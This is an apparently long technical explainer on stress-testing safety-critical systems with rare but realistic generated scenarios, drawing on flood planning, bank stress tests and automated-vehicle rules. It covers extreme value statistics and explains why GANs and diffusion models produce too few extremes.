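# Generating rare but realistic scenarios for stress-testing safety-critical systems

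## What a stress test asks of its scenarios

A stress test checks how a system performs under severe conditions that could really occur. Bank supervisors run such tests on balance sheets, car makers run them on driving software, and a city can run one on its flood defences. The city's engineers start with an archive of daily rainfall maps and a computer model. Each map is a grid showing the depth of rain in every cell, and the model converts it into water levels in the drains, rivers and streets. To find out what would happen on a day far wetter than almost all of those in the archive, the engineers need maps of such days, but the archive has few or none.

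One way to get such scenarios is to train a generative model, a neural network that produces new maps resembling the recorded ones. *ExGAN* (Bhatia, Jain and Hooi, 2021) uses rainfall as its running example and addresses the general problem of producing a wide range of scenarios that are both extreme and realistic. This is difficult because a network trained to imitate an archive mostly produces maps of ordinary days.

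The engineers learn little from running the water model on ordinary days, because they already know the drains will cope. Statisticians call these days the bulk of the rainfall distribution, and the rare, extreme days its tail. The city's safety depends on the tail, a handful of days per century, so two sets of defences with identical records over ten years can differ greatly in the damage they will eventually allow.

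Replaying the worst days on record is a limited stress test because the record contains few extreme events. Bhatia and colleagues trained on roughly 2,560 daily US maps from January 2010 to December 2016. A storm with a one percent chance of occurring in any year has about a seven percent chance of appearing in an archive of that length, so the archive most likely contains none. If one does appear, it shows only one track, and defences that held when the rain fell north of the river may fail when the same rain falls to the south. Engineers may also have built the defences in response to that storm, which would make replaying it a weak test. Finance has the same problem. Gupta and Deo (2026) point out in *Simulating Stress Laws under Extremal Dependence* that the scenarios that cause severe losses are the ones the data represent least.

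Experts can also write scenarios by hand, and they can imagine events that no archive contains, such as a blocked culvert during a spring thaw. But this is slow and tends to produce the disasters that people already have in mind. It is also hard to specify enough detail by hand. A hydrologist can specify "30 centimetres over the western suburbs", but the water model requires a value in every cell, and the pattern of those values determines which streets flood.

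### How three sectors specify severe conditions

Flood planners specify severity as a yearly chance. Current US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, define the "base flood" as one with a one percent chance of being equalled or exceeded in any given year. FEMA's *Base Flood* says that it is also called the 100-year flood, and that federal agencies use it to decide who must buy flood insurance and to regulate new development. The 100 years is a return period, the average time between floods at least that extreme, so two such floods can occur less than a century apart. For rain, NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, publishes the depth that has a 1-in-N chance of being exceeded in any year, for a given place and storm duration. According to the National Weather Service, engineers use these figures to size culverts and roadways.

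Such figures are less certain than they look. In 2018 NOAA raised its 100-year rainfall estimate around Houston from 13 inches to 18, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NOAA Revises Rainfall Qualifying as 100-Year or 1,000-Year Events in Texas* (2018). Amounts that had counted as 100-year events became 25-year events, so anyone who had tested a drain against them had used rainfall with a 4% chance of occurring in any year, rather than 1%. Even a better estimate would not be a scenario, because it gives the depth at only one place, and many different rainfall maps have 18 inches at the same gauge.

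Bank supervisors instead describe a whole situation. *Stress testing* (2026), consolidated guidance from the Basel Committee, the international committee of bank supervisors, calls for scenarios that are "sufficiently severe but plausible", with variables consistent with one another. The committee accepts that bankers may have to go beyond historical data, for instance where the data contain no severe crisis.

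In the severely adverse scenario of the Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026), equity prices fall about 58 percent within three quarters. US unemployment climbs from 4.5 percent to 10 percent by the third quarter of 2027, house prices drop 30 percent and commercial property prices drop 39 percent. The full scenario has 28 variables over 13 quarters, or 364 values that must be consistent with one another. Federal Reserve staff set the path of unemployment using published guides, then use a small model of the economy to find paths for output, income and inflation that fit it.

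The Federal Reserve stresses that its scenario is not a forecast. It expresses severity as the depth of a recession rather than as an annual probability, which leaves room for judgement. Unemployment peaks at 10 percent in both this scenario and the previous year's, but the fall in output from peak to trough shrank from 7.8 percent to 4.6 percent (Federal Reserve, 2026). It is hard to tell from those figures alone which recession is rarer.

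The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sorts traffic scenarios for automated vehicles into nominal ones (foreseeable and uneventful), critical ones, and failure scenarios, in which a component of the vehicle breaks. Critical scenarios include unexpected conditions with "an exceptionally low probability of occurrence", such as heavy rain and low sun glaring into the cameras. Manufacturers may derive them from data or expert knowledge. The values that describe them, such as speeds and distances, should cover what is reasonably foreseeable and "shouldn't be limited to values already observed" in databases. This provision comes close to an official request for synthetic scenarios. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation in March 2026, but it mostly added rules for automated parking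 and left these passages unchanged.

The Commission also suggests an indicative target of at most one death per ten million hours of operation, which is about 1,140 years of continuous driving. A manufacturer that relied only on test driving would need a very large fleet to gather useful evidence about a rate that low.

For some manoeuvres the Commission uses physics to decide which crashes an automated vehicle must avoid. If another car cuts in front of an automated vehicle that is closing on it at 60 km/h, the automated vehicle must avoid a crash when the other car was visible beforehand and the time to collision is above 1.64 seconds. That time is the sum of 0.1 seconds to begin braking, half of the 0.3 seconds that the brakes take to reach full force, and 1.39 seconds of braking at 6 metres per second squared. Below this threshold, the Commission does not assume that the vehicle can avoid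 the collision. A generator that filled a test with cut-ins at half a second would therefore produce many crashes that provide little information about the driving software.

According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a UN forum took the same approach in June 2026 when it adopted the first worldwide rules for fully automated driving, which require a system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must show this through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and their virtual test tools must also meet credibility criteria.

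### What the scenarios are for

People run stress tests for different reasons, and a set of scenarios that serves one reason well can be useless for another.

Often the aim is just to find failures. In the purest version, which bank supervisors call a reverse stress test, analysts start with a bad outcome, such as insolvency, and look for scenarios that could lead to it. The city's engineers could do the same by searching for a storm that tops the levee. Any realistic failure is useful for this purpose. One convincing map that shows the hospital flooded is reason enough to look at the hospital's flood wall, even if the generator produces such floods a hundred times more often than they occur in nature. If the search finds several failures, it helps to know which is the most plausible, since that is probably the one to fix first. Gupta and Deo study this as a separate problem and find the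 most likely combination of risk factors that produces a given loss.

Estimating how often the system will fail is much more demanding, because the probabilities have to be right. Suppose engineers generate 1,000 maps to represent the wettest 0.1 percent of days, and 20 of those maps flood the city centre. The estimated chance of a flood on a given day is 0.001 × 0.02, or one in 50,000, which is about once in 137 years. This estimate is right only if the 1,000 maps contain each kind of storm in its true proportion. If the generator produces the dangerous kind three times too often, the estimate becomes roughly once in 46 years. Inspecting the maps one at a time can't reveal this error, because each map may look perfect even when the proportions are wrong.

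Other users want cases to learn or plan from, such as storms for rehearsing an evacuation or rare traffic scenes to add to the training data of driving software. Variety matters most to these users, because a thousand near-copies of one hurricane give planners only one storm to rehearse. Exact probabilities matter less, and a planner may well prefer a set that over-represents unusual storms, as long as each could happen.

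These purposes conflict in practice. A team that searches hard for failures ends up with a set of mostly failures, so the share of failures in it doesn't measure how often the system fails in the real world. But a set that matches real-world frequencies may contain too few unusual storms for good training.

### Realistic and extreme

All of these uses need scenarios that are both realistic and extreme. Bhatia and colleagues call a generated map realistic if it is hard to distinguish from the training data. To define extreme, the user first picks an extremeness measure E(x), a number that ranks any scenario x, such as total rainfall over the city. The user then picks an extremeness probability τ, the share of real cases that should be more extreme than the scenario wanted. With τ = 0.01, only one real day in a hundred would have more total rainfall than a good sample. A map whose rainfall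 only one day in a million would exceed would miss this target by being too extreme.

A scenario can easily meet one requirement and miss the other. A generated map of a mild autumn shower, with soft edges and a sensible track, may be impossible to tell from a recorded one, but the shower is too mild to test anything. Such a map is a typical sample, one that resembles most of the data. A map with the same enormous depth of rain in every cell from one coast to the other can have a total that matches any τ the user chooses, but no real storm produces rain like that. A levee that fails under it may be sound, and strengthening that levee would use money that could have gone toward fixing a real weakness.

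Most unrealistic samples are less obvious. Suppose two rivers meet in the city, and each has a one percent chance of an extreme flood in a given year. If the floods are independent, the chance of both happening in the same year is one in 10,000. If the same storms always cause both floods, the chance is one in 100. A generator could therefore reproduce each river's extremes exactly and still be wrong by a factor of 100 about the chance of both rivers flooding together. Gupta and Deo prove a general version of this for heavy-tailed risks, whose very large values become rare only slowly. Even if a generator gets the size of each risk's extremes right, it will get the probability of some joint disaster wrong unless it also preserves which risks become large together. The Basel Committee's demand for internally consistent variables reflects a similar concern.

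An extreme map is easy to tell from most of the training data because it is extreme. "Realistic" therefore has to mean that the map resembles real extreme days, or what such days would look like, but the archive has hardly any of those to compare it with. Much of the work on generating extremes is an attempt to get around this shortage.

### How the generators work

Two kinds of generative model produce most of these scenarios. Both start from a collection of recorded scenarios converted into numbers. Bhatia and colleagues, for example, shrank their rainfall maps to 64 by 64 cells, so each map was a list of 4,096 values.

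A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, usually drawn from a bell curve, into a map. The discriminator takes a map and outputs a score for how likely it is to be real. Training alternates between the two. First, the training program gives the discriminator a batch of real maps and a batch of generated ones, and adjusts the discriminator's weights so that it scores the real maps higher and the generated ones lower. Then it holds the discriminator fixed and adjusts the generator's weights to raise the scores of the generated maps. The generator never receives a real map as input. It improves only through the signal passed back through the discriminator about which changes would raise those scores. After many thousands of rounds, if all goes well, the discriminator is little better than chance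 at telling real maps from generated ones. The user then discards the discriminator and keeps the generator.

The network's random inputs are called latent noise. "Latent" means hidden, because nobody assigns the numbers a meaning, but through training they come to determine where the rain falls and how hard. A standard GAN always turns the same noise into the same map, so getting a different map means drawing new noise. Sampling is quick because each map takes a single pass through the network.

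A diffusion model has no opponent. The training program takes a real map and mixes in random noise, following a rule of the form

noisy map = √a × map + √(1 − a) × noise,

where a is a number between 1 (the clean map) and 0 (pure noise). The network receives the noisy map together with the noise level and has to predict the noise. Because the program added the noise itself, it knows the right answer, and it adjusts the network's weights to shrink the error. It repeats this for a huge number of maps at every level of noise. To produce a new map, the user starts from a grid of pure noise and has the network estimate the noise in it. The sampling program removes a little of that noise and passes the result back to the network, typically for dozens or hundreds of steps, until a clean map remains. The starting grid plays the part of the latent noise, though many versions also inject some fresh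 randomness along the way. Sampling takes longer than with a GAN, but training is usually steadier because the network has a fixed target instead of a moving opponent.

In their basic form, both models learn from maps picked at random from the archive, so a kind of storm that occurs on one day in a thousand makes up about one training example in a thousand. They also have no setting for severity. To get another map, the engineer draws new noise and has no control over how much rain the map shows.

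## Choosing how extreme the scenarios should be

Before they train a generator, the city's engineers must choose an extremeness measure E(x), which ranks the scenarios, and an extremeness probability τ, which sets how far up the ranking to go. A poor choice of either can make the test useless, even if the generator is good.

### What to measure

Bhatia and colleagues rank their maps by total rainfall, which is easy to compute but doesn't account for where the rain falls. On a map of 4,096 cells, 10 mm of rain in half of the cells adds up to 20,480 mm, while a cloudburst that drops 300 mm on each of 30 cells adds up to only 9,000 mm. By this measure, the drizzle is more than twice as extreme, even though only the cloudburst would cause flooding.

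The engineers could instead use peak rainfall, the greatest depth in any cell of the catchment that drains through the city. This would pick out a cloudburst over the city, but it would rank that cloudburst above a day when the whole catchment got a steady 150 mm, even though the steady rain may put far more water into the river. Peak rainfall is probably better for testing street drains, and the catchment's average depth for testing a levee.

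Investors mostly care about money, so the natural way for them to measure how extreme a scenario is would be the loss on their portfolio. Suppose a fund owns $100 million of shares in one airline and has bet the same amount against another. If both airlines' shares fall 30 percent in a crash, the fund's gain on the second position cancels its loss on the first. If the first airline's shares fall 5 percent on a quiet day while the second's rise 5 percent, the fund loses $10 million. A measure based on the size of the market's fall would rank the crash as more extreme, even though the fund loses money only on the quiet day.

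For driving software, testers could use the minimum distance between two vehicles, with the sign reversed so that a smaller distance counts as more extreme, but this measure doesn't account for speed. A gap of two metres is normal in a traffic jam, while 20 metres is dangerous at 120 km/h because a car covers it in 0.6 seconds. Time to collision, which the European Commission uses in its rule for cut-ins, accounts for speed by dividing the gap by the closing speed.

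Rainfall is an input to the system, and portfolio loss measures the system's response. Minimum distance can describe either. In a recording of human drivers it describes the traffic, but in a simulation where the software under test is driving, it also depends on how hard the software brakes.

An extreme input often does not produce an extreme response. Sharma, Wasko and Lettenmaier (2018) report that across the contiguous United States, only 36 percent of extreme rainfall events led to a correspondingly extreme river flow. The share was 62 percent when the catchment was already wet and 13 percent when it was dry. If extreme flows are about as common as extreme rainfall, nearly two thirds of them must follow less extreme rain or have another cause, such as melting snow. A generator that produced only the most extreme rain would therefore miss most of the extreme flows that a levee has to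 withstand. More generally, Van der Wiel, Selten and colleagues write in *Ensemble climate-impact modelling* that moderate weather can have extreme impacts, and that two similar events can have very different impacts at different times or places.

A storm with a one percent chance of occurring in a year doesn't necessarily cause the 100-year flood. Engineers can use a measure of the input, the storm itself, to find out whether the defences would cope with a storm of a given rarity. To find out what kinds of day cause damage of a given rarity, they need a measure of the response, such as the highest water level at the levee.

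An input measure has practical advantages. Engineers can compute it from the map alone, and it stays the same when they raise the levee, so they can test two designs against the same set of storms. For a response measure, they have to run the water model on every map, and the ranking may change with each new design. Some training methods also restrict the choice of measure. The method Bhatia and colleagues use requires E to be differentiable, meaning the training program must be able to calculate how a small change in any cell would change E. This is simple if E is a sum, but can be very hard if a flood simulator computes E.

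A reasonable compromise is to include soil moisture in the scenario and rank scenarios by a rough estimate of runoff, the water that the ground can't absorb. The estimate still takes little computation, and it would rank moderate rain on saturated soil above heavy rain on dry soil when the moderate rain sends more water into the river.

### From a return period to a probability

Most planners think in return periods, which have to be converted to a probability per scenario, τ, before they can be used in a generator. If each scenario covers one day, a 100-year event has τ = 1/(365 × 100), or 1/36,500. For daily market data, with about 250 trading days in a year, τ would be 1/25,000.

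This conversion assumes that extreme days arrive one at a time, but a storm can last several days, so extreme days tend to cluster. If they come in pairs on average, days above the level with τ = 1/36,500 still make up one day in 36,500, but the storms that contain them arrive only once every 200 years. Analysts therefore often keep only the worst day of each cluster and count storms instead of days.

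The return period should depend on how long the system has to last and how much risk its owners will accept. A levee that stands for 50 years has about a 40 percent chance of facing at least one 100-year flood, since 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39. For a 1,000-year flood, the chance is about 5 percent. A city that will not accept a 40 percent chance of being overwhelmed should test against floods much rarer than the 100-year flood.

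### From a probability to a severity

The engineers now need to know how much rain corresponds to τ. For moderate values of τ, they can find this by counting days in the record. With 2,560 days of data, the level that one day in a hundred exceeds is just below the rainfall on the 25th wettest day. At τ = 1/36,500, the record is too short for counting, so they have to extrapolate.

The usual tool is the peaks-over-threshold method. The analyst picks a high threshold u, keeps only the days above it, and records each day's excess, the amount by which its rainfall passes u. The analyst then fits a curve to the excesses and extends it beyond the largest one in the record. The curve is the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD), under which the chance that an excess is greater than x is

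P(excess > x) = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ),

or exp(−x/σ) when ξ = 0. The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess. The tail index ξ sets how quickly large excesses become rare. If ξ is zero, each further step of the same size divides the probability by the same factor. If ξ is above zero the tail is heavy, and very large values are much more common. If ξ is below zero, there is a hard upper limit at u − σ/ξ. With u = 100 mm, σ = 20 mm and ξ = −0.1, for example, no day could bring more than 300 mm.

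A theorem justifies using this one family of curves for rainfall, market losses and much else. For a broad class of distributions, the excesses over a threshold follow a GPD more and more closely as the threshold rises. The class includes the bell curve, bounded distributions and power laws, as Huster, Cohen and colleagues (2021) note in *Pareto GAN*. The analyst therefore needs to know only σ, ξ and the share of days above u, not the shape of the whole rainfall distribution.

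If we call that share p, the chance that a day's rainfall exceeds u + x is p times the GPD probability. Setting this equal to τ and solving for the rainfall gives

severity = u + (σ/ξ) × [(p/τ)^ξ − 1],

or u + σ ln(p/τ) when ξ = 0. Bhatia and colleagues use the GPD in this way to turn a requested τ into a target for their generator.

Suppose rainfall in a very wet city exceeds 100 mm on 5 percent of days, and the scale parameter is 20 mm. For a 100-year event, p/τ = 0.05 × 36,500 = 1,825. If ξ = 0, the 100-year level is 100 + 20 × ln(1,825), or about 250 mm. If ξ = 0.1, it is 100 + 200 × (1,825^0.1 − 1), or about 324 mm. The same calculation gives the other levels in this table.

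| Tail index ξ | 1-year level | 10-year level | 100-year level | 1,000-year level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 158 mm | 204 mm | 250 mm | 296 mm |
| 0.1 | 167 mm | 237 mm | 324 mm | 434 mm |
| 0.2 | 179 mm | 283 mm | 449 mm | 712 mm |

The three curves differ by only about 20 mm at the one-year level, which a few years of data can check, but by 199 mm at the 100-year level. If the engineers assume that ξ = 0 and test the defences at 250 mm, but ξ is really 0.2, the rainfall they expect once every 100 years will come about once every five years.

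### How uncertain the extrapolation is

A short record has too few extreme days to show which of these curves is right. For large samples, *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) gives the variance of the usual estimate of ξ as roughly (1 + ξ)² divided by the number of excesses. A seven-year record like the one Bhatia and colleagues used has about 128 excesses if the threshold is set to include the top 5 percent of days. If the true ξ is 0.1, the standard error is 1.1/√128, or about 0.1, so an estimate one standard error too low or too high would be about 0 or 0.2, the values in the first and last rows of the table.

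The table somewhat exaggerates the uncertainty because it holds σ fixed. A fit that overestimates ξ tends to underestimate σ, and the two errors partly cancel. Even allowing for this, the standard error of the 100-year level in the example is about 75 mm, on an estimate of 324 mm. Van Kempen et al. (2021), in *The impact of model structure on extreme events*, warn that a single extra data point can substantially change the fitted distribution, so one large storm next winter could noticeably change the engineers' estimate.

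The result also depends on the threshold. Setting it too low biases the extrapolation by including ordinary wet days that don't follow the GPD, while setting it too high leaves few excesses and makes the estimates erratic. In the seven-year record, raising the threshold so that only 1 percent of days exceed it would leave about 26 excesses and more than double the standard error of ξ, to about 0.22. Lowering it so that 20 percent of days exceed it would leave about 512 excesses and cut the standard error to 0.05, but many of those days would have only moderate rain.

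For data from a bell curve, ξ is zero in the limit, but the excesses approach that limit so slowly that a fit to real samples typically gives a negative ξ, according to Belzile and Davison. A negative ξ implies a maximum possible value, which a bell curve doesn't have. This bias can be hard to see because the fit may still be good near the data but wrong far beyond them, where the stress test uses it.

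Belzile and Davison review more than 40 ways of choosing a threshold and find none entirely satisfactory. They argue that there is usually no "correct threshold", because most distributions change gradually from bulk to tail. In their simulations, the best estimates of the 99.9th percentile usually came from thresholds between the 87th and 90th percentiles, which is lower than the 95th percentile that Bhatia and colleagues describe as common. This suggests that it is often worth accepting some bias to keep more data.

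They also compare the methods on daily rainfall from Padova in Italy, using wet days in July, August and September from 1878 to 2016. Fourteen of the methods fit the GPD directly. Their thresholds ranged from 14 mm to 53 mm and their estimates of ξ from 0.07 to 0.24, yet their 100-year levels all fell between 108 mm and 125 mm. This narrow range is reassuring and fits the record, in which only one day exceeded 117.6 mm.

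Another group of methods mostly uses Hill's estimator, which assumes a heavy tail and estimates ξ from the logarithms of the largest values. Their estimates of the 100-year level ranged from 48 mm to 348 mm. The lowest is clearly wrong, since about 45 days in the 139-summer record exceeded it. With only seven years of data, it is often impossible to spot such an error by counting.

*Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (2023) points out that analysts typically choose a threshold and then treat it as known, so their published intervals for the 100-year level leave out the uncertainty in that choice.

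Instead of extrapolating, the engineers could use an approach described by Van Kempen et al., in which a climate model simulates a very long series of weather and a hydrological model turns it into river flow. With 2,000 simulated years, they could count about twenty 100-year floods and look at what caused each one, which a fitted curve can't show. But the answer depends on how well the two models represent heavy storms, and a short record contains few of them to check the models against.

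Engineers who have only the short record can test at several severities. If the defences in the example hold at 449 mm, they pass the 100-year test under all three values of ξ, and if they fail at 240 mm, they fail it under all three. If they hold at 300 mm and fail at 350 mm, engineers can't tell from the data whether the defences would survive the 100-year rainfall. Reporting the failure in millimetres would then be more honest than reporting it as a return period.

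### When the distribution changes

All of these calculations assume that future days come from the same distribution as past ones. NOAA's increase in the 100-year rainfall levels around Houston shows how much official estimates can change, and climate change is another reason they may change. Suppose warming raises the scale in the example from 20 mm to 22 mm, while ξ stays at 0.1 and rainfall still exceeds 100 mm on 5 percent of days. The old 100-year level of 324 mm would then become a 61-year level.

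Sharma and colleagues stress that more extreme rain doesn't have to mean more flooding. Warming can make storms heavier but also dry out the soil, so engineers who adjust only the rainfall could overstate the change in flood risk. A measure of runoff would include both effects if the scenarios contain realistic soil conditions for the future climate.

Markets can change much faster. A 3 percent fall in one day is rare in a calm year and fairly common during a crisis. A curve fitted to ten years of pooled data averages calm and crisis periods, so once a crisis has begun, it understates the risk of a large loss the next day. Traffic has a similar problem. *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation in peak over threshold* (2025) applies the method to near-misses between vehicles and argues that one fixed threshold per site may be wrong, because the distribution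 of near-misses at a site varies with traffic flow.

Analysts have two common remedies. One is to fit the curve only to a period that seems stable, which discards data. Belzile and Davison, for example, keep just the summer months for Padova. The other remedy is to let the threshold vary with conditions such as the season or the traffic flow. These methods need many observations, so they usually set the threshold fairly low, around the 80th or 90th percentile. Neither remedy shows what the distribution will be in 2050, so the engineers also need a climate projection, which has its own errors.

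"Once in 100 years" is also misleading when the distribution is changing, because the chance will be different long before the 100 years are over. Tying τ to a date or a set of conditions is clearer, as in "rainfall with a one percent chance of being exceeded in 2050".

### When several things go wrong together

Suppose the city can handle a flood on either of its two rivers by moving pumps and crews there, but would be overwhelmed if both flooded at once. The engineers decide to test it against joint floods that have a one percent chance in any year. If the rivers are independent, there is a one percent chance that both reach their 10-year levels in the same year, since 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100. The chance is the same for one river reaching its 2-year level and the other its 50-year level. If the rivers always rise together, a one percent joint flood means that both reach their 100-year levels.

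When a scenario combines two variables, many pairs of values can have the same probability of being exceeded together. *New estimation methods for extremal bivariate return curves* (2021) studies these pairs as a "return curve", which extends the return level from one variable to two. For joint floods on two rivers, each point on the curve is a pair of water levels, one for each river, that the rivers exceed together with the chosen probability. Engineers still have to decide which parts of the curve to test, and the flood defences may hold at one end and fail at the other.

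They also have to define the event. If a flood on either river would overwhelm the city, the relevant probability is the chance that at least one river floods. When each river has an independent one percent chance of flooding each year, that chance is about 2 percent a year, roughly 200 times the chance that both flood. "A 100-year flood in the city" could refer to either event.

Gupta and Deo give a general way to specify such a test. Let Z stand for all the risk factors together, such as the rain in every cell, or every interest rate and share price. Let L₁ to L_K be the losses that Z causes in different parts of the system, and let u₁ to u_K be the levels at which those losses become serious. They define the target as

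Law(Z | L₁(Z) ≥ u₁, …, L_K(Z) ≥ u_K),

which is the probability distribution of all the risk factors, given that every one of these losses is at or above its level. For the city, it would be the distribution of rain and soil conditions on days when both rivers flood. Ideally, a generator would sample from this distribution.

The tester can still set the severity with one number. In an experiment with five reinsurers, Gupta and Deo require every loss to be at least u, which is equivalent to requiring the smallest loss to be at least u. The smallest loss therefore serves as the extremeness measure E(x), and they choose u from its distribution so that the joint event has a probability of 1 or 2 percent. If some losses should have higher thresholds than others, the tester can first divide each loss by its own constant. These constants depend on which combinations of losses the tester judges to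 matter, and τ does not determine them.

Choosing a severity and matching some simple statistics don't fully determine what the scenarios look like. Gupta and Deo construct two systems, each with three losses. At extreme levels, the systems match in how often each loss is large, how often any two are large together and how often the total is large. Yet when the total is extreme, the chance that each of the three losses makes up more than a quarter of it is 5.3 percent in one system and 7.2 percent in the other. If a tester specifies only the individual and pairwise risks, the generator's assumptions will determine how often the most widespread disasters occur.

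## Why generators trained on all the data produce too few extremes

Suppose the city's engineers set a threshold at the total rainfall exceeded on one day in 1,000, and train an ordinary GAN on every map in the archive. If the GAN copied the rainfall distribution perfectly, one generated map in 1,000 would exceed the threshold. The actual share is often much smaller, for any of three reasons. The archive may hold too few extreme days to have much effect on training. The network may be unable to produce very large values, however much data it gets. Or the loss function, the number that training tries to reduce, may give poor guidance about outliers. Adding storms to the training data won't help if the network can't produce such large values, and removing that limit won't by itself teach the network what extreme storms look like.

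### Too few examples

The seven-year archive that Bhatia and colleagues used holds 2,557 daily maps, so a day with a 1-in-1,000 chance appears in it two or three times. The training program draws the maps in random batches of 256 and adjusts the model's weights after each batch to improve the average loss. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance that a batch contains no such day is 0.999²⁵⁶, or about 77 percent. When a batch does contain one, it is usually the only one and counts for just 1/256 of the average.

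A GAN might copy the rainfall distribution perfectly except that it never produces the wettest 0.1 percent of days. Given equal numbers of real and generated maps, the best possible discriminator would classify 50.05 percent of them correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Adding the missing storms would therefore barely improve the generator's score. Similarly, if a diffusion model's error on those days were twice its error on the rest, its average loss would rise by only 0.1 percent. Ordinary variation between batches would easily hide either difference.

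Longer training doesn't fix this. Bhatia and colleagues first trained their network for 500 passes through the archive, which showed it the same two or three storms 500 times each. The discriminator may learn to recognise those storms, but the repetition provides no information about what a different storm of the same severity would look like.

GANs can also fail to generate some modes of the data, a weakness known as mode dropping. A mode is a peak in the data distribution, usually a cluster of similar cases such as hurricanes or winter storms. Schreurs, Fanuel and colleagues (2021), in *Leverage Score Sampling for Complete Mode Coverage in Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained a GAN on points grouped into eight clusters around a ring. Four of the clusters were 20 times rarer than the others, so each held about 1.2 percent of the points. With batches of 64 points, any one rare cluster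 was missing from about 46 percent of batches. An ordinary GAN failed to cover the rare clusters, even though each was about twelve times as common as a 1-in-1,000 day. It also failed on a grid of 25 clusters, ten of them rare.

*Inclusive GAN* (2020) attributes the problem to how GANs are trained. Training moves each generated sample toward some cluster, or mode, of real data, but doesn't ensure that every mode attracts a sample, and small modes are the most likely to be missed. The discriminator often can't correct this. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) cites a 2017 proof that a discriminator of moderate size cannot, in general, detect missing modes. Models that maximise likelihood, the probability they assign to the training data, can't ignore a mode entirely because, unlike GANs, they incur an infinite loss if they give any training example zero probability.

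Looking at samples is a poor way to find these gaps. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) used a second network to label every pixel in 10,000 generated scenes and compared the totals with those for real photographs. A GAN trained on pictures of churches produced too few people, cars and fences. It mostly left them out rather than drawing them badly, and the pictures still looked good. A rainfall generator could leave out hurricanes in the same way, and an engineer looking through its maps would see only plausible wet days.

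This evidence applies only partly to the tail. Bau and colleagues found that GANs skip things that are hard to draw, which are not necessarily rare. The wettest days may also be the far end of a continuous range from drizzle to downpour rather than a separate cluster. Mode dropping is most worrying where extremes have a distinct cause, as in a city where thunderstorms cause most wet days but hurricanes cause the worst ones.

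Newer GANs have reduced the problem but not eliminated it. *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026) still calls it a long-standing challenge and distinguishes it from a subtler failure, in which the generator reaches every cluster but turns many different noise inputs into nearly the same output. A generator with this fault could produce hurricanes at the right rate, but they might all be nearly identical.

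### Networks that cannot produce heavy tails

Even with unlimited data, most generators could not fully match a heavy tail, because of how they turn noise into output. A neural network multiplies its inputs by finite weights, adds constants, applies simple curves to the results and repeats this for a finite number of layers. None of these steps is infinitely steep, so the whole network has a maximum slope k. Two noise inputs a distance d apart therefore produce outputs at most kd apart. Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz continuous.

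Huster and colleagues prove that bounded noise therefore always gives bounded output. If the noise is uniform between 0 and 1, for example, every input lies within some distance c of a central point, so every output lies within kc of that point's output. A bounded layer inside the network has the same effect, because the layers after it receive only bounded inputs.

Huster and colleagues showed this by training a GAN with uniform input noise on a mixture of two Cauchy distributions. A Cauchy distribution has one peak, like a bell curve, but its tails are so heavy (tail index ξ = 1) that it has no mean. The GAN roughly matched the two peaks in the data, but all its samples fell between −15 and 15. In a standard Cauchy distribution, about 4 percent of values fall outside that range, and one in 1,600 is more than 1,000 away from zero.

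The ordinary GAN that Bhatia and colleagues used as a baseline has a bound of this kind. Its last layer is a tanh function, which keeps outputs between −1 and 1, and they rescaled the rainfall data to the same range. If that scaling sets the highest rainfall recorded in any cell to 1, no cell in a generated map can exceed that record. The map's total rainfall can still exceed the record total, because heavy rain can fall in more cells at once.

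Gaussian noise, which is drawn from a bell curve, has no upper limit, but Huster and colleagues prove that a generator fed this noise produces output with either Gaussian tails or no tail at all. Their theorem covers piecewise-linear networks, whose output is a finite number of flat pieces joined at the edges. Many common networks are of this type, including those built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero.

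The proof is easiest to follow with a single noise input z. Because the network has finitely many pieces, it must enter its last one as z increases, and from then on its output is a straight line, wz + b. If w is positive, then for any high enough level x,

P(output > x) = P(z > (x − b)/w),

as long as the output does not also rise at the other end. The right-hand side is the tail of a bell curve, shifted by b and stretched by w. If the output also rises as z becomes very negative, that end adds a second Gaussian tail, and the wider of the two eventually dominates. If the output rises at neither end, it has a maximum. Training can change w and b, but it can't change the shape of the tail.

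A generator with a Gaussian tail can match heavy-tailed data at the 99th percentile and still produce far too few of the largest values. Suppose the large values in some data satisfy P(X > x) = 1/x², which corresponds to a tail index of 0.5. One value in 100 exceeds 10, and one in 1,000 exceeds 31.6. If the generator's output is Gaussian, centred on zero, and has the same 99th percentile as the data, its standard deviation is 10/2.326, or about 4.3. A value of 31.6 is then 7.4 standard deviations from the centre, and the generator has about a 1 in 10 trillion chance of exceeding it.

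If the test requires a value above 31.6, the extremeness probability τ is 0.001. The generator's tail probability q, the chance that one of its samples exceeds 31.6, is about ten billion times smaller than τ. Yet an analyst who compared the two distributions only up to the 99th percentile might see nothing wrong.

A common remedy is to train on the logarithms of the data and then exponentiate the generator's output. This turns a Gaussian tail into a lognormal one, which falls much more slowly but still has a tail index of zero. The heavy tail here is 1/x² = exp(−2 ln x), whereas a lognormal tail falls roughly like exp(−(ln x)²/2s²), where s is the standard deviation of the logarithm. Because ln x is squared, the lognormal tail eventually drops below any power of x. The table compares the two generators when both match the 99th percentile. The logarithm of the exponentiated generator's output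 is Gaussian and centred on zero.

| Level x | Chance in the data | Gaussian output | Exponentiated output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 31.6 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 4,100 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | less than 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 1 in 610,000 |

Exponentiating helps a lot in this example, but values above 100 are still about 60 times too rare. On real data, it doesn't always help. Huster and colleagues measured the error as the area between the real and generated tails on a logarithmic plot. Exponentiating cut this error from 59.5 to 41.0 for the times between keystrokes, but raised it from 8.6 to 9.5 for daily views of Wikipedia articles. Huster and colleagues avoid the problem by feeding the network heavy-tailed noise instead.

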